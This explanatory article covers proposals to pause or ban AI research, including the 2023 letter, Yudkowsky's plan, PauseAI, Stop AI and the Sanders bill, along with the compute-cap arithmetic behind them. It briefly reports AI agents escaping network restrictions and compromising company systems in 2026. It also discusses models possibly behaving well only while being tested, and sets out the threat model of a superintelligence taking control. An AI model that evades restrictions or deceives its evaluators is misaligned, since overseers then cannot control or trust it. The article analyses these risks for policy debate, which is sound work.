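# Banning AI research and development: the case for a complete halt, the positions around it, and using AI while opposing it

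## What a ban on AI research covers, and the positions on either side of it

A ban on AI research and development would outlaw some or all of the work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable: inventing methods, running experiments and training new models. Most proposals would not restrict the use of finished models, for example to draft a letter or check code. The idea became widely known in 2023, when thousands of scientists and business people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, which roughly means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on it.

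People use the word "ban" for very different demands. Some would remove every AI system from the world, while others would forbid a kind of system that perhaps nobody has made yet and leave today's chatbots on sale. Knowing how companies make a model helps to tell these demands apart.

### How companies make a model, and how people use it

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. Developers create the model by training it. They show the network examples, and an algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the network's mistakes.

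*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model on narrower material and reward the outputs they want. They then build it into a product with a chat window, web search and filters, and release it. Some companies let customers use the model only over the internet, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Making a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

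Inference is running the finished model. When a person asks for a travel plan, for example, the model produces one using the weights set during training. Inference also needs chips, and more of them than it once did, because newer "reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

All of this depends on methods such as the transformer, a network design that helps a model pick out the most relevant parts of its input. Most of today's leading models use it. As methods improve, models can reach the same capability with less computation, which researchers call algorithmic progress.

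A ban can apply at any of these points. A law could cap the size of training runs by setting a compute threshold, a total above which nobody may train. The total is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and might be 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Existing models would keep running, and better methods would steadily increase what a developer could get out of a legal run. A law against new methods would prevent those gains, but it would require policing scientists who may own hardly any chips. A law against release alone would still let a company train any model and use it in-house. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a cap that counted only pre-training would miss a growing share of progress.

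### Five questions to ask of any proposal

To understand a proposed ban on AI, a reader needs to know which AI it would stop, which activities it covers (research, training, release or use), how long it would last, which countries it would apply to and how it would be enforced. The proposal's title is a poor guide to these details.

Nearly all proposals for a ban exempt narrow AI, meaning systems for one task or field, such as driving or predicting the shapes of proteins. They differ on which general systems to ban. People in the field usually distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across nearly all mental work, from superintelligence, which far exceeds them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty against AI "substantially smarter than humans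 at all cognitive tasks". *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, applies the term "superintelligence" to any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which most people would call AGI. Stop AI, a protest group that practises civil disobedience, sets a still lower threshold and would ban every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

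So the protesters' ban would cover products that people have used for years. The bill might also cover an existing product, OpenAI's Astra. OpenAI released the model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI.

Proposals differ just as much over which activities to ban. Scher and colleagues would forbid large training runs and research that leads toward superintelligence, but would let people keep using existing models and engineers keep working on self-driving cars. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, says in its *FAQ* that it wants to ban only the development of the largest general-purpose systems. Elsewhere, though, it suggests that governments consider limits on publishing more efficient training algorithms and on advances in computing hardware. Stop AI would also forbid using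 AI to make any images, video, audio or text.

Proposals range in length from six months to forever. A pause is a temporary stop, either for a fixed time or until rules are in place. A conditional prohibition stays until someone meets stated conditions, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Stop AI calls for a permanent ban, as do Sanders and Casar. A later Congress could repeal the Sanders and Casar bill, if enacted, like any other statute, so "permanent" there describes an intention more than a legal effect.

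A national ban stops only the companies that nation can reach. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pact between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore want every country covered. Stop AI would start with the United States, where it believes all the leading companies are, then turn to China and Russia. Sanders and Casar would legislate at home and make international agreements a goal of American policy.

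For enforcement, the 2023 letter relied first on asking companies to stop. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people who break or evade the law, and what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies. Scher and colleagues would have governments locate and monitor the world's AI chips. They think this is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) requires thousands of them.

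### The range, from abolition to acceleration

From the most restrictive to the least, the main positions are these:

1. Abolition of all AI. The writer Bill Weinberg compares AI to nuclear weapons and demands its "total elimination" (Weinberg, in *AI: The Case for Abolition* (2026), allows for no legitimate use). Dan McQuillan, the guest on The Anti-Dystopians' *Abolish AI!!*, a podcast episode, also argues for abolition.
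2. A permanent ban on AGI. Stop AI holds that no experiment could show that such a system would stay safe forever, so nobody should ever make one.
3. A conditional prohibition of superintelligence. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for one, to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".
4. A pause. Developers stop for some months, or until a government has its rules ready, and then carry on under them.
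5. A slowdown or licensing. Development continues at a lower speed, or developers need a government's permission for each large model. Leaders of frontier AI companies have themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).
6. Ordinary product regulation. Companies may develop what they like but must answer for what they sell, as makers of cars and medicines do. A rule that employers disclose when AI evaluates job applicants belongs here.
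7. Acceleration. Development should go faster, with few or no special limits. President Trump stands towards this end: he opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

Despite its name, PauseAI wants a conditional ban on more powerful general systems, to last until researchers know how to make AI provably safe and the systems are under democratic control. Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. The plain six-month pause is the most famous demand, but it has had few defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reports that the organisers of an earlier debate could find nobody to argue for it. People had signed the letter calling for the pause to show support for one or another of the positions it compromised between.

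### Liking AI and wanting more of it

People across this range differ both on whether they like the present AI products and on whether they want anyone to make more capable ones. A single scale from "pro-AI" to "anti-AI" doesn't fit because it combines these two questions.

Use, to begin with, is weak evidence of approval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* gives the results of a survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Of these, 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Among the daily users 48% said they were worried about AI, against half of all respondents, so daily use went with hardly any less worry. Nearly a third of employed people said that their job required them to use it. (The sample came from an online panel with quotas, not from random selection, so small differences mean little.)

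The two questions give four combinations, and each has real occupants.

| | Make more capable AI | Stop making more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes present AI** | OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT and keeps training stronger models | PauseAI, most of whose members consider themselves techno-optimists |
| **Dislikes present AI** | AI Reform, which wants better AI than the industry now makes | Weinberg, who wants all of it gone |

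The "anti-AI" label fits PauseAI worst. Many of its members work in AI development or love gadgets, and the group says it would leave almost all existing AI legal. Scher and colleagues belong in the same cell of the table, or near it, because they used language models to help research and draft their treaty. AI Reform, a campaign that accompanies a book on the industry, considers deep learning incredibly powerful and objects to who directs it and to what end. Its place in the table is the least certain of the four, since "better" AI doesn't have to mean more general or more capable AI.

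The table also leaves out how far a person expects AI to go. In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argued that most people on the supposedly optimistic side were sceptical about superintelligence and saw AI as Silicon Valley's latest hype, to be argued over like social media or cryptocurrency. Someone with this view may oppose a ban on superintelligence simply because they see nothing to ban, without wanting to speed its arrival.

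Labels are hard to apply in education too. *Refusing Educational Technology*, by Shah, Stroupe and colleagues, finds that pure optimists and pure pessimists are rare. Its example is the writer Wendell Berry, who is famous for an essay on why he would not buy a computer but said he wanted only to limit his involvement in harmful technology. Refusal means deciding on principle not to use AI, and a person can do that without calling for any law.

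Polls on AI development itself are hard to interpret. In the poll that Fortune reported, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People who answer "too fast" do not necessarily want a halt, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Yet the Future of Life Institute (2025), the group behind the 2023 pause letter, found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them must have supported both. Many respondents evidently see a slowdown and a pause as compatible, and the condition "until safety is proven" may make a stop much more acceptable.

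### Why people want a ban

The best-known argument for a ban is that a superintelligence whose goals differ from ours might kill everyone or take permanent control. Scher and colleagues warn that even an obedient one could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the strongest technology in the world. Job losses worry a wider public, and in a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 70% of Americans thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities. Stop AI accuses companies of stealing the work of writers, actors and artists by training models on it. Weinberg objects to the environmental impact, citing a United Nations University projection that AI data centres will use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity by 2030, nearly triple the combined annual use of Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. A final concern is that AI systems might become able to suffer,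 in which case companies could be creating enormous numbers of victims.

These grounds do not all support the same ban. People who fear extinction worry mainly about future systems, so they can leave today's chatbots legal. People with environmental objections have reason to restrict the use of existing models too. In the study Weinberg cites, everyday use of finished models accounts for more than 80% of the industry's energy demand, so a ban on training alone would leave most of that demand in place. Artists who object to what companies did with their work are objecting to models already on sale, and freezing capabilities at their present level would not resolve that objection.

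A literal ban on all AI research has few advocates. Weinberg comes close, but he offers no legal definition of AI and does not discuss what would happen to a spam filter, for example. When asked whether they want to ban all AI, PauseAI says no and Stop AI says "Not necessarily". Scher and colleagues want their restrictions on research to be as narrow as possible. Stop AI's answer should be read with some caution, because the group would eventually cap the training of any neural network at 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP, which a good laptop can perform in about a second. That limit would rule out nearly every neural network now in use, including narrow ones.

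## The 2023 letters: a six-month pause or an indefinite shutdown

Two texts from March 2023 made demands that people have argued over ever since. After OpenAI released GPT-4 earlier that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a temporary stop to the training of any stronger model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for some twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little, and published his own demand in TIME.

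### What each text would have stopped

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. Work on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable would continue. By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Some of the signatories ran AI companies. Fortune (2023) listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture alongside Elon Musk.

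The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that the pause did not mean a ban on all AI research and development, or on the use of systems already on the market, and that it concerned a very small number of companies. The institute acknowledged that "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define and suggested using a compute threshold instead, but gave no figure. It expected the letter's wider governance proposals, such as new regulators and liability for harm, to take longer than six months. It hoped that competing companies would use the pause to coordinate, and that the pause would build political will for slower reforms.

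The signatories asked for more than a six-month pause, though. They wanted it to last "at least" six months, and they wanted rules that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". A government that took that standard seriously might not have been able to let training resume in September 2023.

Yudkowsky thought six months was better than nothing, but he wanted every large training run in the world to stop indefinitely. He proposed that governments shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips used to train models) and track every GPU sold. They would also set a ceiling on the computation anyone could use in training, and lower it as training algorithms improved. Militaries would get no exemption. He guessed that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could easily take thirty years or more.

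If the choice were entirely his, he might make one exception, for narrow AI systems trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, as long as developers kept internet text out of the training data and stopped before the systems began to talk or plan. He would drop this exception if it complicated matters even slightly. Small narrow systems needed no exception at first, because the halt applied to large training runs. He did not ask anyone to withdraw GPT-4, and he did not discuss whether companies could keep some clusters to run finished models.

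His remarks on force caused an uproar. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy the cluster by airstrike, and nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. Over the next two days he added that he meant conventional strikes, even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that he still opposed the first use of nuclear weapons. He also distinguished the lawful force behind any law or treaty from unlawful violence. He conceded that striking a country that had not signed the agreement would be extraordinary, though Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor was a precedent. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

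### The extinction argument in six premises

Behind these demands is an argument that Yudkowsky gave in outline and that his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later set out at length. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, gave that longer version. Put together, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level, so continued development will produce superintelligence.
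2. A superintelligence will pursue goals, meaning that it will choose its actions to bring about particular outcomes.
3. If developers use anything like present methods, those goals will not include care for people.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would be able to kill everyone, and would probably do so.
5. Developers would get only one try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.
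6. Researchers are not on track to solve the problem before companies build such a system.

On this view, governments must therefore stop the development. That follows only if we also assume that a halt can work and would do less harm than it prevents.

To support the first premise, Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. Recent evidence also supports the premise, though people who regard AI as hype reject it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July 2026 models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but still rated the risk of catastrophe from those models as low. The second premise has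 become easier to accept since companies began selling agents that work through software tasks for hours on their own, although pursuing an assigned task is not the same as having lasting goals.

The third premise is more contested. Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, argued in 2023 that GPT-4 already understood and acted on most nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. He said that teaching a machine what people value had turned out to be fairly easy. He added that companies have commercial reasons to train AI to be kind and patient, so most advanced systems might end up more ethical than most people. Others reply that a system can understand human values without sharing them, and that a clever one might behave well only while being tested. Barnett accepted that such deception was possible in theory but saw little evidence that training would produce it.

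On the fourth premise he borrowed the economist Robin Hanson's point that a rogue AI would probably want freedom, such as the right to own property and choose its work, and need not want anyone dead. But Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require malice, because he thinks an indifferent system would use the atoms in our bodies for something else. The two sides disagree mainly about how powerful such an AI would be. An AI has reason to trade with people while they can resist it or offer something it needs, but a system as far beyond us as Yudkowsky imagines would have little need to bargain.

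As for the fifth, people have already learned from AI failures that killed nobody. In July 2026, for example, AI agents got around network restrictions during internal testing and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But Yudkowsky was writing about the first "really critical" try, meaning the first system strong enough to win. Whether lessons from weaker systems apply to that one is perhaps the hardest question in the argument, and no experiment on a weaker system can settle it.

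Few experts share Yudkowsky's near certainty. PauseAI cites surveys in which AI safety researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction, at 30% on average, with estimates from 2% to 97%, while AI researchers in general give a median of 5%. The group notes that both samples are probably biased, in opposite directions. Even a 5% chance is a strong reason to pause. The airstrikes are much harder to justify at that level, because they risk nuclear war and could reduce the chance of extinction by at most five percentage points.

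### The evidence of 2026 on alignment

Three more years of work have made it possible to test the sixth premise. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably limit much of the remaining danger.

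The first of these claims is about the limits of present models, so it supports a halt more than it may appear to. If a model is safe because it is weak, that reason will not apply to a stronger successor. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

Some researchers are encouraged by current models but still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned". He would probably trust the considered values of Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, over those of a median human. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives about a 90% chance that today's systems do roughly what developers and users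 intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he thinks this is about 80% likely to stay true up to early superintelligence, for a combined probability of about 72%. He still believes the chance of an existential catastrophe would exceed 10%, because of what the systems might do on the few remaining inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in the same exchange, doesn't accept that last step.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to find out whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the models better behaved or just better at the tests. Outside reviewers may also have little evidence to work with. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes,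 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's case using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the sixth premise, that nobody can yet show that present methods will work on much more capable systems. It does not support the claim that they will almost certainly fail. The moderate version is enough to justify a conditional halt, under which developers have to show that their systems are safe before they continue. Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die requires the other premises to be nearly certain as well.

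### Objections to an open-ended pause, and to calling for one too early

Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good, but thought an indefinite one would probably do net harm. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed date for lifting the restrictions.

One of his worries was that a short pause could become a long one by accident. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which then became a plan to close every plant. If governments demand proof that an AI system is safe, and the fear is that the system hides its intentions, developers might not be able to supply that proof for decades. The Future of Life Institute cited the 1970s halt to recombinant DNA experiments, which did end once scientists had agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference.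 But the letter also named human cloning and changes to the human germline, which many countries still prohibit. Yudkowsky and PauseAI can answer that they want a stop to last until the problem is solved, but someone who signed the letter expecting only a six-month pause can't.

Barnett also argued that a long pause would become harder to enforce over time. In 2023, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of computation cost about a million dollars, and the price of computation has historically halved every two or three years. Even if an international ban made chips about ten times more expensive, three or four halvings would undo the increase within roughly a decade. Some countries profit by staying out of tax agreements, and the rewards for defying an AI ban could be far larger. He concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably require a global police state.

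Yudkowsky's falling ceiling is meant to deal with cheaper training, but simple arithmetic shows how far it might have to fall. Barnett cited an estimate, from computer vision, that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every nine months. To hold capability constant at that rate, the ceiling after *t* years would be

C(t) = C<sub>0</sub> × 2<sup>−t/0.75</sup>

where C<sub>0</sub> is the starting limit. If governments began at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the limit would be about 10<sup>21</sup> after ten years and 10<sup>13</sup> after thirty, which a good laptop can perform in around ten seconds. Progress would probably not continue so fast under a halt, since researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. Still, the sum explains why some advocates want to ban the research itself as well as large training runs. It also suggests that a pause is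 more plausible as a way to gain ten or twenty years than as a permanent arrangement.

Barnett also raised the problem of overhang. If developers stop training while factories keep making chips, they could use the whole stockpile when the pause ends, and capabilities might jump almost overnight. Yudkowsky's plan at least addresses this by closing the clusters and tracking the chips. The letter did not limit chip production, but not many chips would have accumulated in six months.

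Barnett also objects that a pause would delay wealth and medical progress, the main concern of people who want faster development. But much of his case depends on how likely a catastrophe is. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent catastrophe, and he did not think anyone had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. The incidents of 2026 make that position harder to defend than it was in 2023, though they fall well short of showing that extinction is near.

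Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears objected instead to the timing. They worried in 2023 that if advocates warned of disaster and nothing terrible happened for several years, the movement would lose credibility with the public before the real danger came. A demand for airstrikes might also put off people who took the risk seriously but wanted to use AI to improve the world.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can calculate the danger point in advance, and a lab might cross it without noticing. Any call that comes in time will therefore look premature. PauseAI takes a similar line. It does not consider current models an existential threat, but thinks we should act as if very little time is left. Others defended the article as a radical demand that would make moderate ones look reasonable, though the research behind that idea is not especially strong. Public interest in a pause grew enormously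 in 2026, which is some evidence against the fear of wasted support. However, people were reacting to new incidents and warnings, so the early letters may have contributed little.

### From two protesters to the London march

No leading AI company announced the requested pause in 2023, and no government imposed one. In late May that year, people from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but didn't ask anyone to stop. The companies came a little closer to a pause in 2026. Cotra notes that after that year's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety. Reinforcement learning is the part of training that rewards a model for good outputs.

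PauseAI announced its first protest, outside OpenAI's offices, on 5 May 2023. It wants an international treaty, with China among the signatories, to impose its conditional ban on more powerful general systems. Its demand is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to the letter's, though the group focuses on lobbying and peaceful protest. Members' reasons for joining vary, and a founder of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI.

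PauseAI cut ties with PauseAI US, a separate organisation with its own leaders, over the American group's public attacks on the character of people who work in AI. PauseAI considers such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence and a poor way to win over people whose cooperation it needs. Some sympathisers replied that a public movement has to be able to judge the character of powerful people, and that it makes no sense to call this a kind of violence. There is little sign that the two groups disagree about what to ban.

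Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026) reports that two people attended Pause AI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In September 2026, tens of thousands signed up within days after news of AI agents hacking companies. Campaigners gathered outside Downing Street that month. According to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), an Anthropic researcher had just put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Joseph Miller, who directs Pause AI UK, told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause.

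The group marched through London on 21 November. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, puts the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's report *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (Albanian for "the risk of human extinction") says only that hundreds came. Both figures are much smaller than the number of September sign-ups. A similar march in February, from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, had drawn just over 300. One of the November marchers, a 33-year-old who gave his name as Chris, told Anadolu that he wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely.

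## The argument for banning research as well as large training runs

In 2023 Yudkowsky proposed a limit on computation that would fall as training methods improved. By 2025 he wanted governments to outlaw those improvements too. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made that case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in answers to readers on its website. One answer, *Why a research ban?*, calls better algorithms "just as deadly as better hardware". If people could one day train a powerful AI on ordinary home computers, governments would have to police home computers, and any ban would fail sooner.

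A draft treaty by their colleagues, Scher and others, would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on spreading a training run over many small sites, designing better AI chips and improving how the chips are made. If an international office classed such research as prohibited, nobody could fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on narrow AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

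In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares support an exception for medical AI if it is supervised and avoids dangerous generality. They don't favor regulation in general, and they think American drug regulators kill far more people by delaying good medicines than they save by blocking bad ones. The subheading of *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), in the magazine Reason, calls their book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

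### Three ways a limit on computation could fail

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because AI capabilities come from both computation and algorithms, so a law that restricted only one would let the other keep improving.

Their main worry is steady progress in algorithms. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

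Suppose a capability needs C<sub>0</sub> FLOP of training today, and better methods divide that requirement by r every year. It reaches a lower level L after

t = ln(C<sub>0</sub> / L) / ln r

years. For a capability that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP now, a level of 10<sup>22</sup> and a threefold yearly reduction, t is ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and leave runs below 10<sup>22</sup> unmonitored. So a capability at the edge of the forbidden range today would, in a little over four years, be within reach of a developer whom nobody was watching. A good laptop could perform about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a year of continuous running, and on the same trend the requirement would fall that far in between nine and ten years.

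The last step is much less well supported than the first. Ho and colleagues found no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model match a much larger one. Even the halving time is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months, so the 4.2 years could be anywhere from less than three years to nearly eight.

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, introduced in 2017, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2 (range 3.3 to 46). At a rate of threefold a year, that is 1.8 years of progress in one step. Scher and colleagues find jumps especially worrying because governments might get little warning, whereas a steady trend would give them time to adjust the limits.

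A cap on training runs would not have prevented this one. Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. That is 250 times below the level at which the draft treaty would begin monitoring. (Peter Barnett works at MIRI and helped write the treaty. Matthew Barnett, whose objections to long pauses came up earlier, is someone else.)

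The remaining possibility is that someone finds a wholly different way to make AI, perhaps by imitating the brain more closely or by returning to hand-written logical rules. Scher and colleagues expect such methods to need far less computation. As evidence that learning could be much more efficient, they note that people learn from far less data than today's models do, though this gives little indication of when anyone will find a better method. Such a discovery is also the hardest danger to legislate against, because a few people with ordinary computers might make it and nobody can say in advance which field to watch.

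### How quickly methods improve, and whether a cap would slow them

The estimate of threefold a year may be too low, because it covers only pre-training and stops in 2023. With post-training included, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. For models released between 2023 and 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives either 16-fold or about 60-fold, depending on the averaging method. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, could account for about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.

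| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Years from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | about 2.1-fold | 6.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | about 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 2.0 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The highest figures measure how fast developers reproduce a capability that some model already has. One way to do this is to train a small model on the outputs of a large one. Developers can't copy a capability that no model has yet, so the lower estimates are probably the better guide for a ban meant to stop anyone from making the first superintelligence.

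All of these rates come from years in which companies were using more and more computation. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to doubt that methods would improve as fast if that growth stopped. They removed modern improvements from a small transformer and found that most of them saved little computation, with a combined saving of less than tenfold. They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times at a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. When they extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the transformer itself and a better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data accounted for 88% of the gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They suggest that a decade of algorithmic progress may have been worth only about a twentyfold gain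 in efficiency to someone restricted to 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP.

If they are right, a cap on computation would itself hold back the methods, and a separate law against research would matter less. But their experiments were tiny, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale, but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because they had ever more computation to use. A cap would give them a strong reason to look for methods that work on small machines.

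Peter Barnett's research supports that reply. He catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if regulators had capped each research project at the computation used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. A quarter needed almost no computation. He did not count failed experiments, though, and the computation behind a typical innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a cap might hold back future research more than it would have held back past research.

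Supporters of a halt disagree about how much a research ban matters. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes limits on algorithmic research as a helpful extension that "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". Scher and colleagues, writing later that year, call them necessary. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett writes that governments would probably need some of them for any halt of more than a few months. On the evidence so far, a halt of two or three years could probably work without a research ban. A halt meant to last for decades without one would depend on nobody learning to do more with small computers, and people couldn't unlearn a method once it was public.

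Epoch AI suspects that most of the measured progress comes from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms. If so, a law against publishing algorithms would miss most of that progress, and a law broad enough to cover it would have to regulate the people who write, select and clean text for AI companies.

### Would the law deter 99.9 percent of people?

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But they write that making it illegal to publish new ones would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and that police and intelligence agencies could deal with the rest. They give no evidence for the figure. They compare the crime to enriching uranium in a garage, which hardly anyone tries. But uranium is hard to get and enrich, so the rarity of that crime is little evidence that the law deters people.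 Using illegal drugs and illegally copying films are easier, and millions of people do them.

Even if the figure is right, the number of holdouts depends on which people one counts. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and that millions or tens of millions know the basics. If one in a thousand defied the law, that would be five company researchers, 70 conference-goers, or 10,000 of every ten million people who know the basics. If the law deterred only 99%, each group would have ten times as many holdouts. Most of the amateurs could not advance the field, but the experts might, since only eight people wrote the transformer paper.

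A ban could still have a large effect without deterring 99.9%, because it would remove the salaries, grants, journals and conferences that make modern research fast. If it cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.2-fold, the hundredfold reduction that now takes 4.2 years would take about 25. Nobody knows whether a ban would slow research that much, but the size of the slowdown is more useful to debate than the share of people who would obey.

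Critics reply that the work would continue in secret. *Restricting Dangerous Research*, a review of past controls, observes that a single post can spread a new result to millions of people within hours, and that banned papers would reappear on other sites or on anonymous networks. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some secret sharing, but think it would be slow and poorly funded, and even slower if police searched for it. A worse problem is that the people who carried on would be those least troubled by the law, and perhaps by the danger. Scher and colleagues would offer rewards as well as penalties, following the example of a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in paid, peaceful work.

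Deterrence works less well on governments. A scientist recruited by her own state for a secret project has no reason to fear its police. Peter Barnett adds that states may refuse to let foreign inspectors into classified research programmes, even ones that don't break the ban, so rivals couldn't be sure they were complying. But he thinks that because so few people can advance the frontier, a government would find it hard to recruit many of them unnoticed.

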